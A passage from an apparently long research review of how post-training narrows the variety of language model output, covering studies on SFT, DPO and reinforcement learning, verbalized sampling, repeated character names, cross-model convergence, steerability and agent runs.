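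The extra variety can also help in training. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 math questions by each method, then fine-tuned smaller models on the questions and another model's solutions. Before fine-tuning, the smaller models averaged 32.8% on three math benchmarks. Their average fell to 30.6% after training on questions from direct requests, but rose to 34.3% with questions from a plain list and 36.1% with questions from verbalized sampling.

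Verbalized sampling takes more time and tokens than generating a single answer, and quality falls if the model lists too many answers. The basic version somewhat lowered the quality of creative writing, especially in smaller models. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones.

The success of verbalized sampling does not confirm that typicality bias caused the narrowing, because the method could work just as well on a model that SFT had narrowed. In a test on poems with Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model family, diversity under direct requests fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after preference tuning, so more than half of the loss occurred before preference tuning began. Diversity with verbalized sampling stayed at around 30% throughout.

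### Early attempts to locate the loss

Other researchers have also tried to find the stage at which models lose diversity. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF made summaries less varied, both among answers to one prompt and across prompts. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, they found no meaningful difference for instruction following. O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) studied creative tasks and attributed the loss to the reward step, according to Karouzos and colleagues.

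Later findings conflict on which training stage reduces diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it, while Karouzos and colleagues cite another that attributes narrower reasoning to SFT. The studies used different models trained on different data, so differences in the data could explain the conflicting results.

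### Three training routes from one base model

In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues published the most detailed comparison so far. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt from 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, all derived from the same base model. The prompts came from 15 tasks covering summaries, code, math, instructions, stories and questions on which people's values differ.

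The versions were trained in three ways. The Think models learned to write out their reasoning before answering, and their SFT examples came from two other language models. The Instruct models answer directly, and their SFT examples came from a wider range of sources. Both groups then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

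The table shows how much semantic diversity, measured by mean pairwise embedding distance, each stage removed or restored. The figures are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over all tasks.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

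The Instruct route starts its SFT from the Think model that had already been through SFT, rather than from the base model, so its 38% loss is the net result of two rounds of SFT. The Think examples cut diversity to 38% of the base model's level, and the Instruct examples then raised it to 62% of that level. This increase is hard to explain if SFT always reduces diversity.

Karouzos and colleagues think the number of sources matters most, because two related teacher models tend to write similar answers. This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because the Instruct examples also left out written reasoning and included new tasks, such as calling software functions. Any retraining might also restore some diversity to a narrowed model. Nobody trained a version on the same number of reasoning examples from more teachers.

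DPO removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think. Instruct had more diversity left before DPO, but it also lost a larger share of it, about 37% compared with 11% for Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model's answers are nearly alike, the preferred and rejected answers both resemble what it already writes, so DPO changes little. The two routes also used different preference pairs, which may explain some of the difference.

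After all three stages, the Think and Instruct models had nearly the same output diversity. The paper's abstract describes the Think models as having collapsed more overall, but its figures show that the final Think model retained slightly more diversity than Instruct, with higher diversity on 11 of the 15 tasks. The sources of the SFT examples may therefore affect when diversity is lost more than how much is lost in total.

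The 93% for RL-Zero doesn't mean that reinforcement learning generally preserves variety. Each model's reward covered only some of the tasks, so its answers on the others were less likely to change. An average over 15 tasks can also hide a large loss on one of them. In the Instruct route, reinforcement learning removed 5% of variety on average but 37% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The RL-Zero models also improved much less, answering 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A model that still makes most of the base model's mistakes will also keep much of its variety.

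### How much of the loss was among correct answers

For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the fall in diversity remained when they counted only correct outputs.

| Task | Share of the fall that remained among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval) | 83% |
| Math problems | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
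| HumanEval programming problems | under 10% |

So post-training mostly removed errors on HumanEval but mostly removed acceptable variety on IFEval. These shares depend on general-purpose text embeddings, which may miss differences in how programs work.

Correct math answers were already similar to one another before post-training. On GSM8K, the base model's correct answers had a Vendi Score of only 1.7, and the trained models' scores were between 1.3 and 1.6.

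The loss also affected majority voting, in which a program takes the most common of 16 final answers. Voting raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4, mostly because Think was already right 93% of the time. Algebra problems allow a fairer comparison, because an RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning switched off were both right about 49% of the time. Voting added 15 points for RL-Zero and 7 for Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute RL-Zero's larger gain to the greater variety among its correct solutions. However, correct solutions all give the same final answer, whichever method they use. Voting helps when the wrong answers differ from one another, so variety among mistakes may have mattered more.

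The evidence is less clear for stories, which no program can check. For each prompt, the base model's 16 stories were as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, while those from the final Think and Instruct models were as varied as about 2.6. An AI judge preferred the trained models' stories in more than 97% of comparisons. The gain in quality is obvious, but comparing single stories can't show whether the kinds of story the trained models stopped writing were worse.

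The Think model's largest losses were 78% on contested value questions and 79% on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Majority voting made every model less accurate on TruthfulQA because the most common answer was often the misconception.

### Switching off the written reasoning

Think models might give similar answers because writing out their reasoning leads them to the same conclusion each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section so that the models would answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval, but diversity hardly changed, apart from small gains on IFEval and stories that recovered roughly one seventh of what the Think models had lost. However, the models had not been trained to answer this way.

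Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the collapse is in the model's learned weights and that changes at the time of use cannot fix it on their own. Their experiment supports only the weaker claim that removing the reasoning doesn't fix it. Verbalized sampling also doesn't change the weights, yet on Tulu 3 it restored poem diversity to about two thirds of the base model's level. Different models and tasks may explain part of the difference between these results.

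### Why fine-tuning can narrow or widen output

To test whether the examples themselves cause narrowing, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) changed their variety and little else in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. From a collection of simple stories labelled by topic, they built training sets of about 200,000 stories each, with 5, 14 or 48 equally common topics, and fine-tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter model on each set. The model's stories became less varied as the number of topics fell. Because the sets were the same size and came from one collection, this is much better evidence than a comparison of released models.

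They also found that when they fine-tuned on a standard set of instructions and answers, diversity fell as the number of examples rose. In two families of released models, the larger base models wrote more varied stories than the smaller ones, but among the post-trained models, the larger ones generally wrote less varied stories. Larger models fit their training data more closely, which may explain this result.

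*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, published in September 2026 by Skobelev, Fithian and Han, found that more examples brought diversity closer to the human level. The two results are compatible because SFT moves a model towards its examples. Training on more examples makes the model more uniform if the answers are uniform, and about as varied as people are if the answers come from people.

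Skobelev and colleagues also show why a poor fit can err in either direction. Suppose the same training procedure runs many times on different samples of data. If $p$ is the human distribution and $b$ is the average error of the trained models' probabilities, the expected collision gap is

$$\text{variance between runs} + \sum_k b_k^2 + 2\sum_k p_k b_k$$

The variance and the squared errors can only increase concentration, but the last term can be negative. If 80% of people answer yes and the model answers yes 50% of the time in every run, the errors are −0.3 for yes and +0.3 for no. The squared errors then add 0.18 and the last term is −0.36, so the gap is −0.18 and the model is more varied than people. If people divide evenly and the model answers yes 80% of the time in every run, the squared errors again add 0.18 but the last term is zero, so the gap is +0.18 and the model is less varied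 than people.

Small training sets add variance between models. If people split evenly on a yes-or-no question but a small sample happens to contain mostly yeses, the model may learn to say yes 90% of the time. A model trained on another sample might say no 90% of the time. The average of the two models matches the even split, but each model's answers are far more uniform than people's.

To test this on human data, Skobelev and colleagues used four models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. They call these base models, but all four had already been through post-training. Three of them began with overly uniform answers to opinion surveys. After about 3,000 training examples, every model's typical match rate was within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. One model that had started close to the human level got much worse at first. On the US General Social Survey, two of its answers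 matched 2.2 times as often as two people's, until more data corrected this.

Over-dispersion was clearer in programming. The two Qwen models wrote more varied solutions to coding problems than people had submitted, and the two Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning on the human programs moved all four models towards the human level. The comparison excluded code that Python couldn't parse but included model programs that gave wrong answers, while all the human programs were correct. Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may therefore have come from mistakes.

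These results are evidence against the idea that language models inherently produce uniform output, at least at this size. They don't imply that more preference data would restore variety. SFT trains a model to match the distribution of its examples, but preference tuning can train it towards a distribution narrower than human opinion, however many judgements developers collect.

### The lighthouse keeper named Elias

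Training data can also influence which answers a model repeats. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Sil Hamilton and David Mimno asked four models from different developers for 20,000 stories, using five versions of the request "write a story". They found that 88.3% of the stories contained at least one word from a set of 11 that includes the names Elias, Mara and Elara, and that 51.2% contained "lighthouse".

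They then looked for the source in the published training data of Olmo 3, one of the four models. The name Elias occurred about 2.7 times per million words in contemporary novels, 4 in fiction from the web and 53 in the stories used for post-training, but 2,428 in the generated stories. Of the 78,958 post-training stories, 3,053 contained at least one of the 11 words.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes this as tracing the pattern from end to end, which claims too much. Hamilton and Mimno matched words, and some of them, such as "baker" and "mayor", are common enough to appear in stories unrelated to lighthouses. They did not remove the 3,053 stories and retrain the model. They also acknowledge that the frequency of the words in the training data can't explain their dominance in the output.

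The simplest version of typicality bias doesn't easily explain this either. Raising a base model's probabilities to a power makes common answers more common, but these names are rare in both novels and web text. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because a name that is rare on the web can still be likely after a request for a story. The reference model in preference tuning has also usually been through SFT, so it may already have learned the pattern.

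Hamilton and Mimno suggest that alignment training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which were common in the post-training stories. They left this idea for future work. As a hypothetical example, if training ruled out 90% of the stories but none of those with the 11 words, the share with those words would rise from 3.9% to 39%.

The words were more common in later stages, appearing in 3.0% of SFT stories, 8.0% of DPO stories and 10.9% of reinforcement learning stories. For DPO, however, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answers. If the rejected answers contained the words just as often, DPO would have done little to increase their use. The data are public, so somebody could check the rejected answers without training a model.

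### Preferring rare answers, and planning before writing

One way to reduce the narrowing is to choose preference pairs differently. Diverse Preference Optimization (Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025), one of the proposed remedies listed by Karouzos and colleagues, starts with a pool of answers to the same prompt. It picks the rarest high-scoring answer as the preferred one and the most common low-scoring answer as the rejected one. If a pool contains four good stories about lighthouses and one good story about a beekeeper, the beekeeper story becomes the preferred answer, even if a lighthouse story scored slightly higher.

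This stops small differences in reward among good answers from deciding every pair, so a slight preference for familiar answers has less influence. The model learns to write strange, bad stories if the quality threshold is too low, and it may learn to tell the lighthouse story in unusual words if the method measures rarity only by wording.

During pretraining, Springer and colleagues add short tags to passages of text, giving details such as the topic, the place and the people involved. The model learns to write a set of tags and then text that fits them. The SFT examples have tags too, but the loss counts only the answer. The model therefore learns how to write a good answer for given tags without learning which tags are common in the SFT examples. When a user asks for a story, the model first samples tags, perhaps with Baghdad as the location, and then writes the story.

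The table shows the diversity of stories by this method, measured as the average entropy of eight features such as genre, location and the main character's name.

| Model size (parameters) | Standard base model | Ordinary SFT | SFT with tags | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

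Springer and colleagues say the method can reduce the collapse by a factor of six, but it did so only in the largest model. In the others, the factor was between two and four. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests stayed within about 1.5 points of those from ordinary SFT. The language model that wrote the tags also labelled the finished stories, which could favour the method on this measure. However, the method also increased embedding distance on three sets of chat prompts.

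The method requires pretraining a new model on tagged text. When Springer and colleagues used the tags only during SFT, diversity stayed close to that of ordinary SFT. A model pretrained with the tags also lost nearly all of the benefit if it skipped them when writing. The experiments stopped at 2.5 billion parameters and didn't include preference tuning, which might narrow the choice of tags again.

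## How uniform the output of released models is

The experiments with tagged pretraining used models that the researchers had trained themselves. Most people use models whose makers publish little about the training, so outsiders can only sample the answers and compare them with something else, and the results depend heavily on what they choose. Many of the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

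### One model and one prompt

When a prompt states the desired distribution, the model's output can be compared directly with it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, ran such tests on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In one, the prompt asked for a single letter per call, A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. In 200 separate calls at temperature 1, the model answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time, so the instruction changed which letter the model gave but did not produce a mix.

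| Requested distribution | What GPT-4o produced in 200 calls |
|---|---|
| Always 5 | 5 every time |
| A 70%, B 30% | A every time |
| Three options at 50%, 30% and 20% | The first option 98% of the time |
| 1 and 5 equally often, never 2, 3 or 4 | 1 every time |
| 1 to 5 equally often | The same number 94% of the time |

Raising the temperature can't repair this. Jang and colleagues also looked at the scores the model gave its two leading options before softmax, which are called logits. If the gap between two logits is $g$, the odds between the options at temperature $T$ are

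$$e^{g/T}$$

For the 70–30 request, the gap was 14.75 nats, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely as B at temperature 1. At a temperature of 2, the highest that OpenAI's interface allows, A is still about 1,600 times as likely. Odds of 70 to 30 would need a temperature of about 17, but text-davinci-002 already produced nonsense at 1.9. When the request is for two equally common options, no finite temperature makes them exactly equally likely. Stating the percentages widened the gap between A and B, which was only 6.5 nats without them.

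These results come from one fairly old model. Jang and colleagues repeated some of the tests on five others, and the newest OpenAI model was much less extreme.

| Model | Favourite when asked for a random number from 1 to 100 | Share of calls | Most common letter when the request was 70–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 99% |
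| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 77% |

GPT-5.4 produced 59 of the 100 possible numbers in 200 calls, where a uniform random draw would produce about 87 different ones. When asked to give the numbers 1 to 5 equally often, it gave one of them 46% of the time instead of 20%. A 77–23 split, however, is close to what its prompt requested, so it is not a collapse.

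All six models could describe the distributions that they failed to sample from. Jang and colleagues measured the error as total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions identical. Across five target distributions, GPT-4o's error averaged 0.52 when it gave one answer per call and 0.03 when it listed twenty answers in a single call. The lists came in almost the same order every time, so the model was writing out a sequence with the right proportions rather than making twenty random draws. Verbalized sampling, which asks for several answers with their probabilities, relies on the same ability.

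One possible workaround is to have the model first write down a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if the number is below 0.7. GPT-4o applied this rule correctly in every case, but it always answered A because its "random" numbers for this task all lay between 0.23 and 0.65.

Character names are a partial guide to whether a model's stories resemble one another, and a better one than single letters or numbers, which are the easiest outputs to collapse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models. In the main runs, each story had to include five pictograms in a fixed order. The study measured the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name. Under ordinary prompting, this chance averaged 7.3%, and the most common name went to more than a fifth of all named characters. The chance ranged from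 3.8% for GPT-5.4 Nano to 18.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In the four model families with a reasoning mode, switching it on didn't reduce name repetition.

As a human baseline, the study used registers of real given names. In French, Leo was the most common name in both the stories and the register, but it was given to 16.6% of characters and only 0.7% of newborns. The gap is large, but births are an imperfect baseline because novelists may also have favourite names. The right comparison would be a large set of human stories written from the same pictograms.

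Banning the 20 names that a model used most cut the chance of a shared name from 7.3% to about 1.6%, which removed most of the concentration. New favourites also appeared, such as Hemlock for Gemma, so the paper's description of the effect as displacement is partly fair. The models also used more invented names, and the share of English names found in the register fell from 52% to 20%. The ban worked badly on Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named characters before and now named 78 of them Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine.

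*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test of one model at a time, and compares 20 leading models with human writers. Its prompts include a request to roll an imaginary 20-sided die, as well as creative and factual requests with many acceptable answers. The benchmark sorts a model's answers into groups of equivalent ones and counts the groups, according to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), which used it. People labelled 1,100 pairs of answers to establish what counts as equivalent.

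The benchmark's quality score assumes that after each answer the user asks for another with probability $p$. The chance of reaching the tenth answer is therefore $p^9$, or about 13% when $p$ is 0.8.

All the leading models gave significantly less varied answers than the human writers, and larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family. Models became more varied when earlier answers stayed in the context and the user asked for a new one, so a person who keeps asking in one conversation will see more variety than a hundred people who each ask once.

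### Different models, the same answer

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that using several models adds little variety, either for one user or across a population, because different models converge on the same ideas. They chose 100 open-ended requests that users had sent to chatbots and sampled 50 answers to each from every model, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The main results cover 25 models.

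When one model answered the same request several times, the average cosine similarity of its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used phrases such as "sleek, without compromising" in advertising copy for a set of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page, which is less surprising because the same company makes both.

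The best-known example is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers in two dimensions and saw two main groups, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined these claims. They collected new metaphors from 15 more recent models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and also analysed answers from 43 open-weight models that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. Three clustering methods found more than two clusters at nearly every setting. In the new data, the two-dimensional plots showed only 25% to 41% of the variation between answers.

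They then had a language model label what each answer compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the older ones. The weaver appeared in only 3.3% of the older ones, so describing it as the second cluster was wrong. The older answers were still very similar across models. Two answers drawn at random from that pool will nearly always come from different models, and there is about an 81% chance (0.902 × 0.902) that both compare time to a river.

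The new answers also included rarer comparisons, such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. Many of these came from five models that often offered several metaphors to choose from. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2 when every comparison in every answer was counted, but 1.9 among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor.

Time was also an unusually favourable example for the claim. Schaeffer and colleagues had fixed twelve topics before collecting data, including love, travel and the Internet. Of these, time had the most similar answers within each model, and the third least varied answers when the models were pooled.

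Their objection to the similarity scores is more serious, because it affects the whole study. Jiang and colleagues had compared a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. But two advertisements for iPhone cases share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8.

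Some of the effect survived. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. This seems to be real evidence of repetition, but it is far weaker than a comparison with unrelated requests suggests. (The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes that comparison as only a reference for the scale.)

Neither study asked people for metaphors about time. Comparing time to a river is an old cliché, and we don't know what share of people would use it. Without that figure, we can't tell how much of the 80% or 90% is due to mode collapse and how much reflects the way people usually write about time.

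Other tests found that models differ from one another. In Jang and colleagues' random-number test, each of six models gave a narrow range of numbers, but the six had five different favourites. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* gave nine open-weight models a list of 300 US airports and a description of a traveller, and asked how likely each destination was. Each model settled quickly on its top destinations, but the models agreed little with one another. Even among Llama models of different sizes, agreement on the top five destinations stayed below 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and changing the model altered the distribution more than changing the prompt did.

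The two sets of results can both be right. A request for a metaphor has a familiar answer that appears throughout the training text, but the question of where a traveller from Indianapolis should fly has no stock answer. Models are therefore likely to converge most where human writing already has a standard answer. Researchers could test this hypothesis by asking people the same questions and checking whether the models agree most where people do.

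### Viewpoints, and whether context can change them

A uniform answer does less harm if users can change it by saying what they want. For example, suggesting a meat dish by default matters little if the model suggests a vegan one to anyone who mentions being vegan. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes default collapse from steerability. Default collapse means that a model's answers concentrate on one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify any. Steerability is the model's ability to take another perspective when prompted to.

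The researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, each expressing one side of a cultural difference such as individualism against collectivism. Each training run favoured one side, but in some RLHF runs the researchers reversed the preference on a random 25% or 45% of the questions. They tested the models on different dilemmas, including some about work and family, two subjects left out of training.

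After a small fraction of the first pass through the data, the models chose the side they were trained toward on nearly all the new dilemmas. Steerability fell more gradually. Under stronger training, a model told to answer as a collectivist would still choose the individualist option. The trend was similar for supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO.

When asked which of the two answers was the collectivist one, the models increasingly got it wrong, mostly on the same questions where steering failed, so they didn't seem to be mainly refusing. Further training on this recognition task alone raised both recognition and steerability in Llama 3.1 from near zero to over 90%, while the model largely kept its default. The recognition prompts resembled the steering prompts, so part of the recovery may be transfer between two similar tasks. In free writing, some models could still argue for a side they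 no longer chose from a list, although this ability also declined with more training.

These experiments show that one-sided training can damage steerability, but not how often it has done so. Dierking and colleagues say that their set-up is not meant to describe deployed models, which developers train on many kinds of data at once. The test was also strict, counting a dilemma as steerable only if the model gave the requested answer the higher probability for both sides. A model that had only become less likely to give the requested answer could therefore fail along with one that had lost the ability to give it.

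Simulated surveys give some evidence of how uniform released models' output is. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 opinion questions and 100 personas, each described by race, sex, age, education, income and party, then compared the pooled answers with those of real Americans. The total variation distance between the two was 0.46, compared with 0.22 when they asked the model directly how the public would answer. They also repeated 100 persona-question pairs 50 times each, and for 57 of the pairs the model gave the same answer every time.

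The consistency shown by that last figure is a fault only because each six-trait persona stands for a large group of people who disagree among themselves. A real person who answered the same question 50 times would also be fairly consistent. The distance of 0.46 is better evidence, because differences between the personas could have made up for the sameness within each but didn't.

The party labels steered the model, but not reliably. On 16 of the 25 questions with enough data, the model's simulated Democrats and Republicans differed in the same direction as those in the real survey. Shuffling the answer options and rewording the questions raised this to 19, an encouraging but small improvement.

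Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tastes without distinction*, did a similar exercise with music, using a US survey of 9,249 people and about 555,000 simulated responses from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The simulated people liked too many genres, and the links between their tastes and their race or gender were exaggerated. A model can therefore respond to context and still reduce each group to a stereotype.

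Earlier models' book reviews also leaned towards approval. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) use "generative monoculture" to mean output narrower than the human writing a model probably learned from. They took 742 books with ten reader reviews each from Goodreads, had models write up to ten reviews of each book, and used a classifier to mark every review as positive or negative. The table gives the share of books whose reviews averaged above 0.95, which in practice means all the reviews were positive.

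| Source of the reviews | Books with an average above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Goodreads readers | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, Llama 2 after supervised fine-tuning | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat, after RLHF | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

Asking for a review in the voice of a particular person lowered the figure for Llama 2 Chat to 58.1%, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stayed above 97%. This is fairly clear mode collapse, because many of the books had a mixed reception and a critical review can be as good as a positive one. The models are old, though. The prompt also named a book to review without giving the model an opinion to express, so the result is more about the models' default behavior than about how well they can be steered.

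### What happens to people's own writing

A model whose output lacks variety can affect writing that people consider their own. According to Wu and colleagues, Padmakumar and He (2023) found that argumentative essays written with a language model's help were less varied than essays written without it, partly because the model's own text was less varied. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes the problem as a social dilemma, in which each user benefits from the help but everyone's work, taken together, becomes less varied.

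How much a model narrows what people write depends on what they do with its suggestions. Suppose half of all writers ask a model for a metaphor about time and accept the first one, and the model mentions a river 80.5% of the time. Two writers chosen at random have at least a 16% chance of both using a river metaphor from the model. If only one in ten of all writers does this, the chance is about 0.6%. Editing, rejecting and asking again all weaken the effect, so measuring a model's output can't replace an experiment with writers.

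### How far the results depend on wording, quality and the human baseline

Almost all the tests above repeat the same prompt word for word, but real users word their requests differently. Jang and colleagues asked four small open-weight models questions such as which US city they lived in, 200 times each. With one wording, Qwen3-8B's answers had an entropy of 0.38 nats, equivalent to about 1.5 equally common cities. Spreading the calls over ten paraphrases of the question raised the entropy to 2.37 nats, or about 11 cities. Changing only spaces and punctuation made little difference. Across all the questions and models, paraphrasing added about one nat on average, which multiplies the effective number of answers by 2.7.

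Each paraphrase may have its own fixed answer. If so, a user who repeats a question in the same words sees no more variety, but answers across all users vary more than a fixed-prompt test implies. Paraphrasing doesn't always increase variety, though. Jiang and colleagues found that paraphrased requests could also produce identical phrases, and Llama 3.1 8B's answers became slightly less varied on one question where they had already been very diverse.

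Deliberately asking for variety works better than accidental rewording. Jiang and colleagues tried a decoding method called min-p, which excludes tokens that are improbable compared with the most likely one, at a temperature of 2. It reduced extreme repetition, but 61% of pairs stayed above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p may not increase diversity, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods. They also report that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied in embedding space. The chance of a shared character name fell by 89% when the model wrote the story with placeholders and then proposed several sets of names with probabilities. Rejecting names that had already become common lowered the chance to 0.4%, using 3.3 times the usual number of tokens.

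By contrast, simply telling a model to avoid clichéd names had no measurable effect. So models can often give rarer answers, but the user has to know how to ask for them.

Wu and colleagues found that models' programs were less varied than people's even when both were correct, so mistakes can't explain that difference. Their comparison is the best check in released models on another objection, that post-trained models may look uniform because they have stopped making mistakes. It used correct solutions to 100 easy competition problems from people, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The models' solutions covered a narrower range of algorithms and shared much more of their code.

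Quality can explain some of the uniformity. The models' programs generally ran faster and used less memory than the human ones, and most users benefit from losing slow algorithms. The models were also more than twice as accurate as the human submissions, which a diversity score doesn't measure. The pattern isn't universal either. The Qwen models that Skobelev and colleagues tested wrote more varied code than people did, counting wrong answers.

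A human baseline also usually pools work from many people, while the model's outputs all come from one model. This comparison is appropriate for studying what happens when a million programmers consult the same model, but it doesn't show whether a model is less inventive than a person, because one person asked to solve the same problem twenty times might also repeat one approach.

### Which models the results cover

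Research on released models goes out of date quickly. The table lists the studies by the models they tested, with the most recent work first.

| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, newer than those in *Artificial Hivemind* |
| *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* | Mostly small or light models, including GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V4 Flash |
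| Jang and colleagues | Mainly GPT-4o, with shorter tests of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and others |
| Dierking and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, after additional one-sided training |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Models up to early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 |
| *NoveltyBench* | 20 leading models as of April 2025 |
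| Wu and colleagues | Llama 2, Vicuna, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet |

The viewpoint results therefore all come from older or specially trained models. Sampling from a stated distribution has been compared directly across models released at different times, but the results show no simple trend. GPT-5.4 was much more varied than GPT-4o, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, released between the two, gave the same random number in all 200 calls.

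## The claim that goal-directed autonomous use narrows output further

Most tests of released models collect single answers or stories. When a model works as an agent, the user sets a goal and mainly sees what comes out after many model calls. Several researchers have given reasons to expect more uniform output from this kind of use. Together, their reasons make up an argument with four premises:

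1. A stated goal and a fixed format shrink the range of answers beyond what the goal requires.
2. Training a model for agent work concentrates its behaviour further.
3. A loop that keeps whatever scores well, and shows the model a record of its own earlier work, narrows over time.
4. Agents that read one another's output converge.

The conclusion is that a model working autonomously towards a goal produces less varied output than the same model answering single requests.

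Different writers make different parts of this claim. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Price of Format* that the fixed layout around a chat message restricts what a model writes. Ou (2026), a software engineer, makes a similar argument about goals in a blog essay, *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*. He thinks a workflow that must deliver usable code every cycle leaves no room for exploration.

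Fu, Cao and colleagues argue in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) that reinforcement learning can favour a few reliably rewarded behaviours and make other valid strategies rarer. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, studied agents that edit code to improve a score. They argue that keeping only the improvements amplifies the model's existing preference for certain kinds of edit. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a case study of one run, reports that the agent's proposals became more cautious after failures. In groups of agents, each added agent contributes less, which Chen and colleagues attribute to shared training and pressure towards consensus.

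All four premises could be true and the conclusion still false. Agent training changes the model itself, so it may narrow the model's single answers as much as its work as an agent. If so, the effect would cancel out in a comparison of the two uses of the same model. The premise about loops applies only to workflows that keep the outputs that score well, and many don't.

The premise about linked agents applies only to systems with more than one agent, and even there the number of agents may not matter. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves that when all the agents in a group run on the same model, one copy of that model playing each role in turn produces the same distribution of transcripts, given the same instructions, context and sampling settings. If such a group converges, the cause must be what the model reads at each step.

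### Why agent runs might vary more

The argument also leaves out anything that could make agents more varied. According to *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026), agents can behave differently in repeated runs from identical starting conditions, because their behaviour depends on what has already happened in the run. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) describes agent loops as more flexible than a fixed sequence of steps, but less predictable in cost and performance. Tools can also bring in outside material, such as an unusual web page that may lead the model to an idea it would almost never have produced alone.

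Small differences accumulate over a long run. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, and at each step it has a 90% chance of taking one action and a 10% chance of taking another. The probability that two runs take the same action at any one step is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the probability that they match at all 20 steps is 0.82²⁰, or about 2%.

The entropy of one such choice is 0.325 nats. If the choices are independent, their entropies add up to 6.50 nats, so the runs are as varied as about 666 equally likely paths. The result depends heavily on how sharp each choice is:

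| Probabilities at each step | Chance that two 20-step runs are identical | Effective number of paths |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 2% | 666 |
| 95% and 5% | 14% | 53 |
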